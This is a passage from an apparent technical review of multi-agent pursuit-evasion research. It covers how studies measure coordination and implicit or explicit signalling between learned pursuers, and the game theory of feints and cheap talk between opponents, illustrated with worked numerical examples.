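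Unlike a capture rate, this comparison controls for individual skill. It doesn't show how the pair produces its gain, so Atif and colleagues call a pair coordinated only if its members also catch evaders together, or stand on opposite sides of an evader, more often than random pursuers do.

### Trained pairs that gang up

Atif and colleagues applied these tests to two pursuers chasing two evaders on small boards. All four agents learned as they played 200,000 games. One pursuer could make a capture alone, so the game allowed teamwork without requiring it. The researchers varied how the agents learned, how fast they moved and whether they got tired, which gave 24 combinations on each board.

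On the five-by-five board, trained pairs caught more than their members' separate contributions in only two of the 24 combinations. The gains were about 1 and 2 extra captures per 100 steps, and they disappeared when the pursuers stopped making the occasional random moves left over from training. No pair coordinated on an eight-by-eight board. The chases on the smaller board looked like group hunting because both trained pursuers were close by at a capture more often than random pursuers in 20 combinations, but they stood on opposite sides of an evader less often in 21. Two pursuers that each chase the nearest evader would produce much the same pattern.

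Atif and colleagues expected centralised learning to help because it assigns a value to each combination of the two pursuers' moves. It didn't help when each pursuer chose its own move by averaging over what its partner might do. When both carried out the highest-rated combination together, they caught faster evaders on the small board in 23.7 steps instead of 40.8, and the pair outperformed its individual members. Even then, they were together at captures no more often than random pursuers. On the larger board, choosing moves jointly made them slower, probably because they had never tried most of the combinations they rated best.

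Measuring coordination by how well one pursuer's move predicts its partner's can be misleading, as one result on the larger board shows. Some pursuers broke ties between equally rated moves by taking the first on the list, which was a step to the right. This shared habit made their moves more closely related in all 12 comparisons, although it gave neither pursuer any information about the other and they never coordinated by the stricter definition.

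### Looking for influence in the pursuers' paths

In a continuous arena, researchers can look for one pursuer's influence in another's path. Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, borrowed a method from ecology called convergent cross mapping. If pursuer X influences pursuer Y, then Y's path should carry traces of what X did, and it should be possible to work out X's position from Y's path. The method goes as follows:

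1. For each time t, collect Y's recent positions in a list (yₜ, yₜ₋τ, yₜ₋₂τ, …), where τ is the gap between readings.
2. Find the other times when Y's list looked most similar.
3. Look up where X was at those times and average the positions, giving closer matches more weight. This is the estimate of X's position at time t.
4. Measure how well the estimates correlate with X's true positions, then repeat with longer stretches of the recording.

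If X influences Y, the estimates improve as the recording gets longer and then level off. This is the convergence in the name. They improve because a longer recording contains closer matches. We test whether X influences Y by predicting X from Y, a direction that is easy to get backwards.

Two pursuers that ignore each other still both follow the evader, so the path of one helps to predict the path of the other even without cooperation. Barton and colleagues therefore replaced one pursuer's policy after training, making it move like a double pendulum instead of chasing. If a team-mate's path still reflects that pursuer's movements, a shared target can't be the reason, because that pursuer no longer follows the evader.

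The experiment had three kinds of team, each with three pursuers that shared a reward. The evader learned in every case. The pursuers' top speed was 0.8 times the evader's, which is too slow for three pursuers to block every direction in the open, though this arena had walls. Training lasted 100,000 games, and each team then played ten test games of 2,000 steps.

| Team | Average reward (the paper's scale) | Influence of the replaced pursuer |
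|---|---|---|
| Chasers that run straight at the evader | 1.85 | None detectable |
| Chasers linked by simulated springs | 4.29 | Strong |
| Learned pursuers | 13.70 | Barely more than for chasers |

The springs pushed and pulled each pursuer according to the others' positions, so the pursuers had to influence one another, and the method detected this. The learned pursuers scored more than three times as much with hardly any detectable influence, so a high score isn't reliable evidence of coordination. Influence alone doesn't make a good team either, since the most tightly linked pursuers were far from the best.

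These learned pursuers may have cooperated at times. Barton and colleagues also leave that possibility open, calling the effect too weak for strong conclusions.

A pursuer that swings like a pendulum is no use as a partner, so a good team-mate might well ignore it. Sharma and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later wrote that other studies had found significant influence between pursuers trained with this method. The method dates from 2017, so the experiment is more useful for learning how to interpret scores than for judging what current agents can do.

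*Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018) proposes adding the influence score to the pursuers' reward so that an experimenter could raise or lower coordination. It predicts that pursuers rewarded for very little influence would do well at a partner's expense, while pursuers rewarded for as much influence as possible would react to each other's movements and ignore the evader. Useful coordination probably lies between these extremes.

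### Recent studies of group tactics

Several recent studies describe tactics that look cooperative, but they offer different kinds of evidence. In *Emergent behaviors in multiagent pursuit evasion games*, Xu and Dang (2025) trained two pursuers on a bounded grid against evaders that also learned. The pursuers succeeded in 99.9% of 1,000 games with random starting positions. Xu and Dang defined six basic actions for a single pursuer, which give 21 pairings for two, and used a clustering program to group recorded chases with similar paths. They identified four joint tactics: a winding approach that encircles the evader in a corner, a stepwise approach to a corner, confinement against an edge from the same side, and a pincer attack on the flanks.

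Clustering is a good way to find recurring patterns, and it is less selective than picking a few striking recordings. But it groups paths by shape, and a shared shape may not reflect cooperation, since two pursuers acting independently can also trap an evader in a corner. Running a lone pursuer against the same evaders would show how much the second pursuer contributes to the 99.9%.

The 2024 eLife study of collaborative hunting by Tsutsui and colleagues includes that comparison. As the last section described, a lone pursuer rarely caught an evader that could accelerate harder, while two pursuers with a shared reward divided the work between chasing and blocking. The evader learned as well, and the pursuers also faced evaders controlled by people. Tsutsui and colleagues argue that dividing roles this way doesn't require elaborate reasoning about a partner's intentions, because a learned mapping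 from current positions to actions is enough. Their result fits Korf's view that simple decisions can achieve a lot, but here the pursuers learned how to respond usefully to a partner instead of following a response written into their rule.

Atif and colleagues expected the same pattern but found the opposite. Their pursuers were together at captures least often when the evaders were faster. The studies don't necessarily conflict. On Atif and colleagues' small boards, even a slower pursuer could make captures alone, so it had less reason to wait for a partner or go round to the evader's other side. The studies also used different learning methods and measures of coordination.

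In *AMBUSH* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the pursuers are coordinated by design, because one central planner directs them all. They know the whole map and the evader's position. The evader can move up to twice as fast as they can, but it notices a pursuer only within a certain distance and with no obstacle in the way. The planner sends some pursuers, the attackers, to the middle of gaps between obstacles, and places others, the hiders, out of sight near the corners of obstacles. The attackers drive the evader towards the hiders, which then ambush it.

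The planner searches possible roles and positions by simulating how the chase might continue. A pretrained neural network ranks the options and replaces many of these simulations, which raised the capture rate by 25% and shortened captures by 17.1%. The evaders varied in ability, and people controlled some of them, including in tests with real robots.

A hider waits behind a corner for much of the chase without moving towards the evader, which a greedy pursuer would never do. The study is therefore good evidence that coordinated roles can help slower pursuers, but not that separate agents learn to cooperate, because the planner makes the team work much like a single agent with several bodies.

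### Joining a team of strangers

Pursuers that trained together have had thousands of games to get used to each other, whereas ad hoc teamwork means working well with unfamiliar team-mates without agreeing on anything beforehand. Barrett, Stone and Kraus studied it in *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain* (2011). Asher and colleagues place that paper among studies that use a toroidal board and require four pursuers to block the evader on all four sides. In such a game, a newcomer can't leave the capture to its team-mates, because all four pursuers are needed.

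Pursuers trained together have an advantage because they can rely on conventions. Suppose an evader has two exits. In one team, pursuer 1 has learned to cover the west exit and pursuer 2 the east, while a second team has learned the reverse. Both teams win every time. If we pair pursuer 1 from the first team with pursuer 2 from the second, both go west and the evader leaves through the east. Each pursuer plays as well as before, but their conventions are incompatible. This is a realistic worry, because Sharma and colleagues report that teams trained separately under identical conditions behave in a variety of ways.

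A pursuer that joins strangers has to work out what they do while the chase is going on. It can begin with a few possible kinds of partner and update their probabilities as it watches. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be a chaser, which runs straight at the evader 90% of the time, or a flanker, which does so only 30% of the time. After two straight runs, the probability that it is a chaser is

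0.5 × 0.9² / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.9

The newcomer should now probably go round to the far side and leave the direct chase to its partner. In Haynes and Sen's simpler approach, each pursuer first assumed that the others were like itself and corrected that assumption whenever a clash proved it wrong. Correcting it takes time, and a correction learned from one partner may be wrong for the next.

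Swapping partners between separately trained teams is an easy version of this test, and Atif and colleagues include it among their measures. A large drop in captures suggests that the original partners had learned to rely on each other's habits. A small drop may mean that the pursuers are adaptable, or that they ignored their partners all along and so were unaffected by the change. To distinguish these, we can apply the earlier calculation to the mixed teams and check whether their members catch more together than the sum of their separate contributions.

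## How do pursuers signal to one another?

In the example with two exits, both pursuers went west because they had learned different conventions. Either pursuer could have prevented this by sending a message or by looking at which way the other was heading. Researchers have studied both messages and movements as signals. It is fairly easy to show that these carry information, but much harder to show that a pursuer's partners use it.

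### Sharing sightings

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared learning pursuers that share information with the same number of pursuers that learn alone. The evaders moved at random on a grid, and each pursuer could see only the nearest evader within a limited distance. In the first test, Tan added a scout, which moved at random and couldn't catch evaders, but reported its moves and sightings to a pursuer. The pursuer knew where the scout had started, so it could use these reports to work out where an evader was relative to itself. For example, if the scout is three squares east of the pursuer and sees an evader two squares north of itself, the evader is three squares east and two squares north of the pursuer. A pursuer with a scout needed fewer steps to catch an evader, and the benefit grew with the scout's range of sight.

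Tan then had two pursuers scout for each other. Sharing helped when they could see far enough, but made their training worse when their sight was short. A short-sighted pursuer kept losing the evader before its partner could learn to catch up with it, so many of its reports were of little use. After training, these pairs did no better than pairs that shared nothing.

In a harder version, both pursuers had to be on the evader's square or next to it to capture it. With two evaders on the board, pursuers that ignored each other often chased different ones and failed. They did much better once each could see its partner's position, which served as an implicit signal, and better still when they also signalled explicitly by sharing sightings.

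Both improvements slowed early learning because they gave each pursuer more situations to learn about. If a pursuer can see two squares in every direction, the evader is either on one of 25 squares or out of sight, which makes 26 situations. If the position of the pursuer's partner also has 26 possibilities, there are 676 situations in total.

Tan's pursuers could also exchange whole policies or records of successful chases. They learned faster, but eventually performed no better than pursuers that had learned alone. A partner's experience mostly saves a pursuer time, whereas a report of a sighting gives it information it could not get by practising more.

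### Messages without fixed meanings

Jim and Giles (2000), in *Talking Helps*, let the meanings of messages evolve instead of fixing them in advance, as Tan had. Four pursuers that could not see one another had to surround an evader on a 30 by 30 toroidal grid. At every step, each pursuer wrote a string of 0s and 1s on a message board that all four could read. It chose its move and its next string based on the message board and the evader's rough distance and direction. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful rules, produced the rules for both moving and messaging.

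Messages can help pursuers distinguish situations that otherwise look the same. Without them, a pursuer that wants to step south can't tell whether a partner is already there. Jim and Giles found that teams with messages outperformed teams without them, and that longer messages improved performance further. Their pursuers also did better than those in earlier studies with similar evaders. One of their two evaders ran in a straight line, like the one that Haynes and Sen's greedy pursuers rarely caught.

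Longer strings make the search for a good rule much harder. Jim and Giles divided the evader's distance and direction into 32 combinations, so a pursuer without messages needs a response to each of 32 situations. If each of the four pursuers writes one digit, the message board has 2⁴ = 16 possible contents and a pursuer faces 512 situations. With two digits each, it faces 8,192. Jim and Giles therefore evolved pursuers without messages first, then gave them one digit and later a second. Each enlarged rule at first produced the same behaviour as the old one, and the pursuers began to use the new strings as evolution continued. This took much less time than starting with the longer strings.

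Some of the benefit may have come from memory rather than communication. The pursuers had no memory of their own, but each could read the string it had written in the previous step, so it could have used the message board to store information for itself. Comparing these teams with teams whose members could read only their own strings would show how much the partners' messages contributed.

In later systems, neural networks usually learn messages and movements together, and they can also learn when to send a message. IC3Net (2018) gives each agent a gate that it can open or close at every step, so an agent can learn to stay silent. Silence may benefit a pursuer when rewards are individual, because a pursuer that reports an evader could lose the capture to a partner. It may also help when communicating is dangerous. SHADOW, the 2026 pursuer that revealed its own position whenever it asked for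 the evader's, learned when to ask, although it asked a control unit rather than a team-mate.

### A team without a message channel

Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, studied three pursuers that had no message channel but could see every player's position and heading. The players moved in a toroidal arena, and at every step each chose a new heading and could turn to it instantly. The pursuers trained independently, and they received 50 points for a capture and lost 0.1 points for every step without one.

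The evader did not learn. It followed a fixed rule, choosing the heading θ with the lowest value of

U(θ) = Σ (1/dᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ)

where dᵢ is the distance to pursuer i and θᵢ is the direction in which that pursuer lies. The cosine is highest when the evader runs straight at a pursuer and lowest when it runs directly away. Dividing by the distance gives nearby pursuers more weight. The evader therefore tends to run through the widest gap between pursuers.

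Slow pursuers that start with random policies almost never catch this evader, so they have few successes to learn from. Grupen and colleagues solved this problem with two curricula, training programmes that start with easier tasks.

The first curriculum concerned speed. The pursuers began at 1.2 times the evader's speed, and over eight training sessions their speed fell in steps of 0.1 to 0.4 times the evader's. Within a session, the speed ratio after i rounds of training was

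target + (start − target) × max(1 − i/15,000, 0)

In the first session, for example, it fell from 1.2 to 1.15 after 7,500 rounds and reached 1.1 after 15,000. It then stayed there for the rest of the session's 50,000 rounds.

In the second curriculum, which concerned behaviour, a greedy rule steered each pursuer straight towards the evader early in the first session. This worked because the pursuers were still faster, and it gave them examples of successful captures. They could learn from these examples because their learning method, DDPG, can use moves that a different policy chose. The pursuers then followed their own policies, with some random variation so that they would try new moves.

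Neither curriculum was enough alone. Pursuers trained only with the speed curriculum made occasional captures, but too few to improve. Those trained only with the behaviour curriculum made no progress. Those trained with neither, at a constant speed ratio of 0.7, never earned a positive reward.

Grupen and colleagues compared the fully trained team with three others. The greedy team ran straight at the evader. A second learned team had the same training, but each pursuer could see only itself and the evader. The third team used a hand-written pincer strategy that exploited knowledge of the evader's rule. On a toroidal board, a pursuer can approach the evader directly or across an edge, so the pincer strategy considered nine routes for each pursuer, or 9³ = 729 combinations for the team. At every step it chose the combination that made the evader's best heading as bad as possible.

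Each team played 100 games at each speed, and Grupen and colleagues averaged the results over five repetitions.

| Team | Does each pursuer take account of the others? | Result as the pursuers slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | No | Success drops at a speed ratio of 1 |
| Learned, team-mates hidden | Not during the chase | Fails at 0.8 and below |
| Pincer | Yes | Fails at 0.8 and below |
| Learned, team-mates visible | Yes | Still succeeds at 0.5 |

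(Another passage in the paper puts the other teams' failure below 0.8, without including 0.8 itself.)

The two learned teams make the most informative comparison, because the only intended difference between them was whether the pursuers could see one another. The pursuers that could not see their team-mates had trained that way from the beginning, so their failure can't be explained by suddenly losing information they were used to having. They still coordinated to some extent by learning fixed roles. In 100 successful games, each of them caught the evader from almost the same angle every time. The pursuers that could see one another also had preferred angles, but they varied them. Fixed roles worked when the pursuers were at least as fast as the evader and failed when the pursuers were slower.

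The pincer comparison is harder to interpret. Grupen and colleagues classify the pincer team as capable of implicit communication because each pursuer adjusts its position to those of the others. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020), in *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, had used almost the same strategy as an example of a team that does not communicate. The pincer's failure shows that the learned team had a better strategy, but not that more communication made it better.

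### Why half the evader's speed was enough

To block every direction around an evader, three pursuers must each move at least 0.87 times as fast as it does. That threshold applies to point capture on an infinite plane, with an evader that takes any gap, and none of these conditions held in the experiment.

On a plane, an evader that gets out of the ring of pursuers can keep running, so slower pursuers usually have only one chance, but on a toroidal board it soon meets the same pursuers again. We can picture the board as one tile in an endless floor of identical tiles, each with its own copy of the three pursuers. An evader that escapes between two of them is running towards copies of all three. The pursuers can therefore regroup and try again until the game ends, after at most 500 steps in this experiment.

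The pursuers also didn't have to reach the evader's exact position. The 2020 version of the experiment counted a collision as a capture, so the players' sizes gave the pursuers a capture radius. By Garcia and Bopardikar's formula for the blocked angle, a pursuer moving at half the evader's speed blocks 60° on each side when it is two capture radii away. Three evenly spaced pursuers at that distance can therefore block every escape direction, at least for a moment. Neither paper gives the players' sizes, so it is unclear how much this helped.

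The evader's rule has weaknesses too. Suppose all three pursuers are equally far away, one due west, one due east and one 10° north of east. The whole south side is open, but the two eastern pursuers outweigh the western one, so the evader heads 10° south of due west, almost straight at the western pursuer. As the evader gets closer, that pursuer's weight increases and the evader turns away, but by then it has lost time. If the pursuers are equally far away and evenly spaced, their effects cancel out and the rule gives no heading.

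The learned pursuers had many thousands of games to discover such weaknesses. An evader that planned ahead, or learned during training as they did, might escape them easily, so the result is poor evidence that three pursuers at half speed can catch a capable evader. The comparison between teams is more reliable because all of them faced the same evader in the same arena.

### Measuring influence in bits

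To look for implicit signals more directly, Grupen and colleagues used a measure called instantaneous coordination. It asks how much one pursuer's action reveals about another pursuer's action in the next step. Formally, it is the mutual information

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

where a is A's action at one step, b is B's action at the next, and the sum runs over all pairs of actions. The probability p(a, b) is how often the two occur together, while p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. If the actions are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a)p(b) and the result is zero.

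Suppose A and B each go left half the time and right the other half, and B usually does the opposite of what A has just done.

| | B then goes left | B then goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A goes left | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| A goes right | 3/8 | 1/8 |

If the actions were unrelated, every entry would be 1/4. The two entries of 3/8 contribute 2 × 3/8 × log₂(1.5), or about 0.44, and the two entries of 1/8 contribute 2 × 1/8 × log₂(0.5), or −0.25. The total is about 0.19 bits. If B always did the opposite of A, the total would be 1 bit.

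The learned pursuers that could see one another scored up to 0.375 bits per step on average, and their score rose as they became slower. No other team scored above 0.15. In the left-or-right example, a score of 0.375 would mean that B does the opposite of A about 84% of the time, and 0.15 would mean about 72%. The pursuers in the experiment could choose from many more headings, so these percentages only give a sense of scale.

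Grupen and colleagues also found that the measure was above its average for that game in 10–15% of steps for most teams, but in nearly 30% for the learned team at low speeds. In recordings, the learned team's pursuers seemed to adjust slightly to one another's movements as they closed in. Occasionally one moved away from the evader to keep the formation intact.

### Phantom coordination

The greedy pursuers' scores also rose slightly at low speeds, even though each one ignored the others. Grupen and colleagues call this phantom coordination. They examined games in which the pursuers moved at 0.4 times the evader's speed and had no chance of catching it. In one stretch of 60 steps, the three greedy pursuers formed a triangle around the evader. Two approached from above and below. The third was equally far from the evader in both directions around the board, so it switched between left and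 right as the shorter route changed. The evader zigzagged in the middle until a gap opened. The pursuers' movements were related only because all three were following the same evader.

Instantaneous coordination can be high even when pursuers are not signalling to each other. As an extreme example, suppose the evader steps east and west alternately, and pursuers A and B each copy its last step. Whenever A steps east, B steps west next, and the reverse. A's step therefore predicts B's next step exactly, and instantaneous coordination is a full bit, although A and B may not even know about each other. The correlation comes from their shared target, the same problem that led Barton and colleagues to replace one pursuer with a pendulum.

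Some of the learned team's 0.375 bits may therefore be phantom coordination. Comparing the learned team with the greedy team helps, but subtracting the greedy team's score wouldn't remove the problem, because the two teams chase differently. A team that keeps the evader hemmed in for longer may make it zigzag more, which would strengthen the relationship between the pursuers' movements even if they ignored one another.

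The measure can also miss a real signal. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, point out that it averages over situations in which the same message may call for different responses. Suppose that in half of all positions, B goes north when A sends "west" and south when A sends "east". In the other half, B does the reverse. B then goes north half the time after either message, so the measure is zero even though the message determines B's move in every position.

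### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which another agent changes its behaviour in response to a message. A pursuer that always sends "west" before going west shows positive signalling even if none of its team-mates pay attention. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that an informative message does not guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore it.

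Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to send informative messages that nobody uses. In each round of their game, two agents saw a new table of payoffs, sent each other a symbol and then chose actions at the same time. In the smallest version, with two actions and four symbols, the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own action was about 0.20. They then trained agents with every symbol replaced by a random one before it reached the other agent, and the mutual information between the symbol an agent originally sent and its action was still about 0.20.

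This happened because the same layers of the neural network produced both the action and the symbol, so information about the action ended up in the symbol as a by-product. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for the two, the figure fell to 0.03. In the normal game, changing a symbol had almost no effect on the receiver in about 89% of rounds, because the receiver could already predict the other agent's action from the payoffs and had little need for the message. Pursuers that can see one another could easily be in a similar position, sending messages that accurately describe movements their team-mates can already see.

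Evidence that a pursuer listens to messages has to come from the receiver, and even then it can mislead. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests for listening in a pursuit game with four learning agents by training a separate network to predict an agent's action from the messages it receives. Predictions were most accurate with messages that could contain any numbers, and nearly as accurate with messages made of bits. Longer messages or larger vocabularies generally improved accuracy. But accurate predictions don't prove that the agent is listening. If A sends "north" because it sees the evader there, and B goes north because it also sees the evader there, A's message predicts B's action even if B never reads it.

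Lowe and colleagues recommend changing only the message. They also use mutual information in their measure, the causal influence of communication, but calculate it separately for each situation. Suppose A is equally likely to send "west" or "east" in one position. If B goes east 90% of the time after "west" and 10% of the time after "east", the influence is about 0.53 bits. If B goes east 90% of the time after either message, the influence is zero, however well the messages match B's actions across many games. The calculation has to hold constant everything else that could affect B's choice, including the evader's position.

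Even when a pursuer demonstrably responds to a message, the response may not be useful. Under the formal definition, an agent shows positive listening if any message changes its behaviour compared with a blank one, so a pursuer would qualify even if the message only confused it. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) is even more permissive, since it counts an agent that processes a message and then disregards it. That seems too loose for a pursuit game, where a message that a pursuer disregards can't help catch the evader.

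An experimenter can test whether messages help by training one team with a message channel and another without it, then comparing their capture rates. Lowe and colleagues warn against switching the channel off after training instead, because removing any input the network was trained with, even a useless one, can disrupt the network. The comparison can still miss communication if the team without messages reaches the same capture rate by learning a convention. But if adding the channel reliably improves the capture rate, the agents must be using it.

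By this standard, the best evidence for implicit signals in Grupen and colleagues' study is the difference in captures between the two learned teams, not the 0.375 bits. Only the team that trained with a view of its team-mates succeeded at low speeds, which is good evidence that the pursuers used what they saw of one another.

To test what pursuers infer from each other's movements, an experimenter could pause a game with three pursuers and give one of them, B, a false position for another, A, without changing the positions of the evader or the third pursuer. The false position should be one A could plausibly have reached, since a network may react strangely to an impossible one. If B's heading changes, B is responding to A's position and not just to the evader. Repeating this with different positions would show which of A's movements matter to B, and doing it throughout whole games would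 show whether B's responses help the team catch the evader.

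## When does a false signal pay?

An evader, unlike a pursuer's team-mate, gains whenever the pursuer goes the wrong way, so pursuers have good reason to distrust its signals. Whether a false signal works therefore depends on what the pursuer expects.

### A feint at two exits

Suppose an evader is heading for one of two exits, left or right, with equal probability, and only the evader knows which. It must first lean to one side. A pursuer sees the lean and then commits to guarding one exit. The lean is honest if it is towards the evader's exit and a feint if it is towards the other. A feint wastes a little time, which lowers the chance of escape by 0.1 whichever exit the pursuer guards.

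| | Chance of escape if the pursuer guesses wrong | Chance of escape if the pursuer guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Honest lean | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Feint | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the pursuer always goes the way the evader leans, an evader that feints escapes with probability 0.8 and an honest one with probability 0.2. But a pursuer that knows the evader always feints will go the opposite way, and the probability of escape falls to 0.1.

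To find the equilibrium, let f be the probability that the evader feints and q the probability that the pursuer follows the lean. The evader's chance of escape is

0.2(1 − f) + 0.8f = 0.2 + 0.6f if the pursuer follows the lean, and

0.9(1 − f) + 0.1f = 0.9 − 0.8f if it goes the opposite way.

These are equal when f = 1/2, and the evader then escapes half the time whatever the pursuer does. The evader escapes with probability 0.9 − 0.7q after an honest lean and 0.1 + 0.7q after a feint, which are equal when q = 4/7. If both players treat left and right alike, the only equilibrium is f = 1/2 and q = 4/7.

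At this equilibrium the lean doesn't change the pursuer's 50–50 belief about which way the evader will go, because half of the evaders that lean left go left and half go right. A feint therefore doesn't count as a false signal under the definition used here, which requires a wrong belief, even though the pursuer goes the wrong way after four feints in seven. The evader still benefits from being able to feint. If it could only lean honestly, the pursuer would always follow the lean and the evader would escape 20% of the time instead of 50%.

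The pursuer follows the lean slightly more than half the time, even though the lean is uninformative, because doing so removes the evader's advantage from leaning honestly. If the pursuer ignored the lean and picked an exit at random, the evader would have a 0.55 chance of escape with an honest lean and only 0.45 with a feint. The evader would then stop feinting, and the lean would become informative again.

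### Free messages between opponents and between partners

A lean affects the evader's chances directly, but a shout does not. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it affects the players' payoffs only through the receiver's response.

Suppose the evader shouts "left" or "right" instead of leaning, and the pursuer guards the left exit 80% of the time after "left" and 30% of the time after "right". The evader will always shout the opposite of the exit it plans to take. The shout then reveals the exit, so the pursuer should change its response. Both players keep adjusting until the pursuer ignores the shouts and responds the same way to either one. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) cites proofs that no communication takes place when messages don't directly affect payoffs and the receiver's gain is the sender's loss.

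Between players with strictly opposed interests, signals that don't directly affect payoffs deceive no one at equilibrium. Deception requires an opponent that makes mistakes, a movement the deceiver has to make anyway, or private information that matters for a limited time.

Messages that don't directly affect either player's payoff work much better between partners than between opponents. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values of that information into ranges and reports only which range contains the true value. The more similar the players' preferences, the more informative the signals can be.

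For example, a scout tells a pursuer where an evader is hiding in a 100-metre corridor. The evader is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The pursuer wants to stop exactly where the evader is, but the scout wants it to stop 10 metres further along. Each loses in proportion to the square of the distance between where the pursuer stops and where it wanted the pursuer to stop. If the pursuer believed exact reports, the scout would add 10 metres to each one, and the pursuer would learn to subtract 10. The most the scout can credibly report is whether the evader is in the first 30 metres or beyond. The pursuer then goes to the middle of that stretch, at 15 or 65 metres. If the evader is at exactly 30 metres, the scout wants the pursuer to stop at 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so both reports suit the scout equally well. If the evader is anywhere else, the scout does better by reporting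 truthfully.

If the scout and pursuer disagree by one metre, the scout can distinguish seven stretches of corridor. If they disagree by 25 metres or more, it can't credibly report anything. If they agree completely, as under a shared reward, the scout can give exact, honest reports because it gains nothing by lying.

### Opponents that make mistakes

In the two-exit game, a feint is better than an honest lean whenever the pursuer follows more than 4/7 of the time. If the pursuer follows 70% of the time, the evader has a 0.59 chance of escape by feinting and a 0.41 chance by leaning honestly. If the pursuer follows only 40% of the time, the evader should lean honestly, which gives it a 0.62 chance. To exploit a pursuer's mistakes, the evader therefore needs to know whether the pursuer follows too often or too rarely.

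The evader may also face a mix of credulous pursuers, who always follow the lean, and strategic ones, without being able to tell them apart. If 30% are credulous, the strategic pursuers can follow about 39% of the time, which brings the overall follow rate back to 4/7, and the evader gains nothing from the credulous minority. If 80% are credulous, the overall rate stays above 4/7 even when the strategic pursuers always go the opposite way. The evader then feints every time and escapes from 80% of the credulous pursuers and 10% of the strategic ones, or 66% overall.

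In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) studies lies told through free messages when some players are not fully rational. In some leading cases, rational players exploit the less rational ones but are not fooled themselves, as in the example with 80% credulous pursuers. According to Hendricks and McAfee, the model also has equilibria in which a fully rational liar sometimes fools a fully rational receiver, so the presence of a few credulous players can make it possible for rational players to deceive each other.

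### Feints that use up resources

In Hendricks and McAfee's own model, sending a false signal takes forces away from the main attack. An attacker divides its forces between two targets, one of which it values more. The defender gets an imperfect signal about which target faces the larger force, and then divides its own forces. The defender can't simply ignore the signal, because the attacker would then have no reason to waste forces on a feint, and the signal would be worth following.

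How the attacker feints depends on how well the signal reflects the division of forces. Let p(x) be the probability that the signal points to a target that faces a share x of the attacking force. If p(0.3) is above 0.3, the signal points to a small force more often than its share of the attack would suggest. Hendricks and McAfee call such a signal noisy. The attacker then always makes a small feint and keeps most of its forces for the real target. If p(0.3) is below 0.3, the defender will rarely notice a small feint. They call this kind of signal revealing, and the attacker then sometimes sends everything to the real target and sometimes sends more than half of its forces to the other one.

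A sharper signal can help the attacker. Suppose each side has a total force of 1, and the attacker cares about only one target and wants to outnumber the defender there. If the signal reveals almost nothing, the attacker can expect an advantage of about 0.5. If p(x) = x, its expected advantage is zero. If the signal almost always points to the larger force, the advantage rises again to about 0.25, because the attacker can then reliably produce a false signal with just over half its forces.

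The signal usually stays informative at equilibrium in this model, unlike the lean in the two-exit game. The difference comes from the defender's attitude to risk. A risk-averse defender prefers to spread its forces, so it shifts them towards one target only if the signal indicates that an attack there is more likely. A risk-neutral defender cares only about the average outcome, like the pursuer in the two-exit game. Hendricks and McAfee find that when the signal is revealing, a risk-neutral defender learns nothing from it at equilibrium but still has to respond to it.

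The main historical example is the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944. The Allies invented an army near Dover, with inflatable tanks and plywood aircraft, to suggest a landing at Calais. The German command took the Normandy landing for a diversion and kept 19 divisions at Calais after the invasion began. This was a false signal in the full sense, because the German command held a wrong belief and the Allies gained from it. A single success like this is compatible with equilibrium, where feints fool a well-informed defender only some of the time.

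### Hiding a destination

An evader can also benefit from hiding its destination without pointing to a false one. *The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023) studies a Mover that crosses a grid to reach one of two stocks of bananas, and only the Mover knows which one is its goal. After each step the Mover takes, the Eater eats one banana from either stock or half a banana from each. When the Mover reaches its goal, it gets whatever is left there. The Eater never catches the Mover, but its problem resembles that of a pursuer that must build up defences at two exits before it knows which one the evader will use.

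The Eater maximizes the smaller of the two amounts it could eat, one for each possible goal, without trying to guess which goal is the true one.

Rostobaya and colleagues call a step ambiguous if it changes the distance to both goals by the same amount, and explicit if it brings the Mover closer to one goal and takes it farther from the other. At equilibrium the Mover takes a shortest path and makes all its ambiguous steps first. After an explicit step, the Eater eats from the stock the Mover has just approached. After an ambiguous step, it compares the two values of

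c = bananas already eaten at a goal + the Mover's remaining distance to that goal

and eats from the goal with the lower value, or half from each if they are equal. The value c is the total the Eater will get from a goal if it eats only there from now on, so the lower value marks the case it needs to improve.

Suppose both goals are four rows north of the Mover, one two columns to the west and the other two columns to the east. The eastern goal is the true one. While the Mover is between the goals' columns, steps north are ambiguous and steps east or west are explicit.

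| The Mover's path | Bananas eaten at the eastern goal |
|---|---|
| Four steps north, then two east | 4 |
| Two steps east, then four north | 5 |
| One step west, four north, then three east | 4.5 |

On the first path, the Eater splits its banana during the four steps north and then eats two whole ones at the eastern goal. On the second, the early steps east make c lower for the eastern goal, so the Eater keeps eating there for two more steps before splitting. On the third, the step west is a feint. It reduces the Mover's loss by half a banana during the steps north, but the Mover then has to take an extra step east, which adds a whole banana to that loss.

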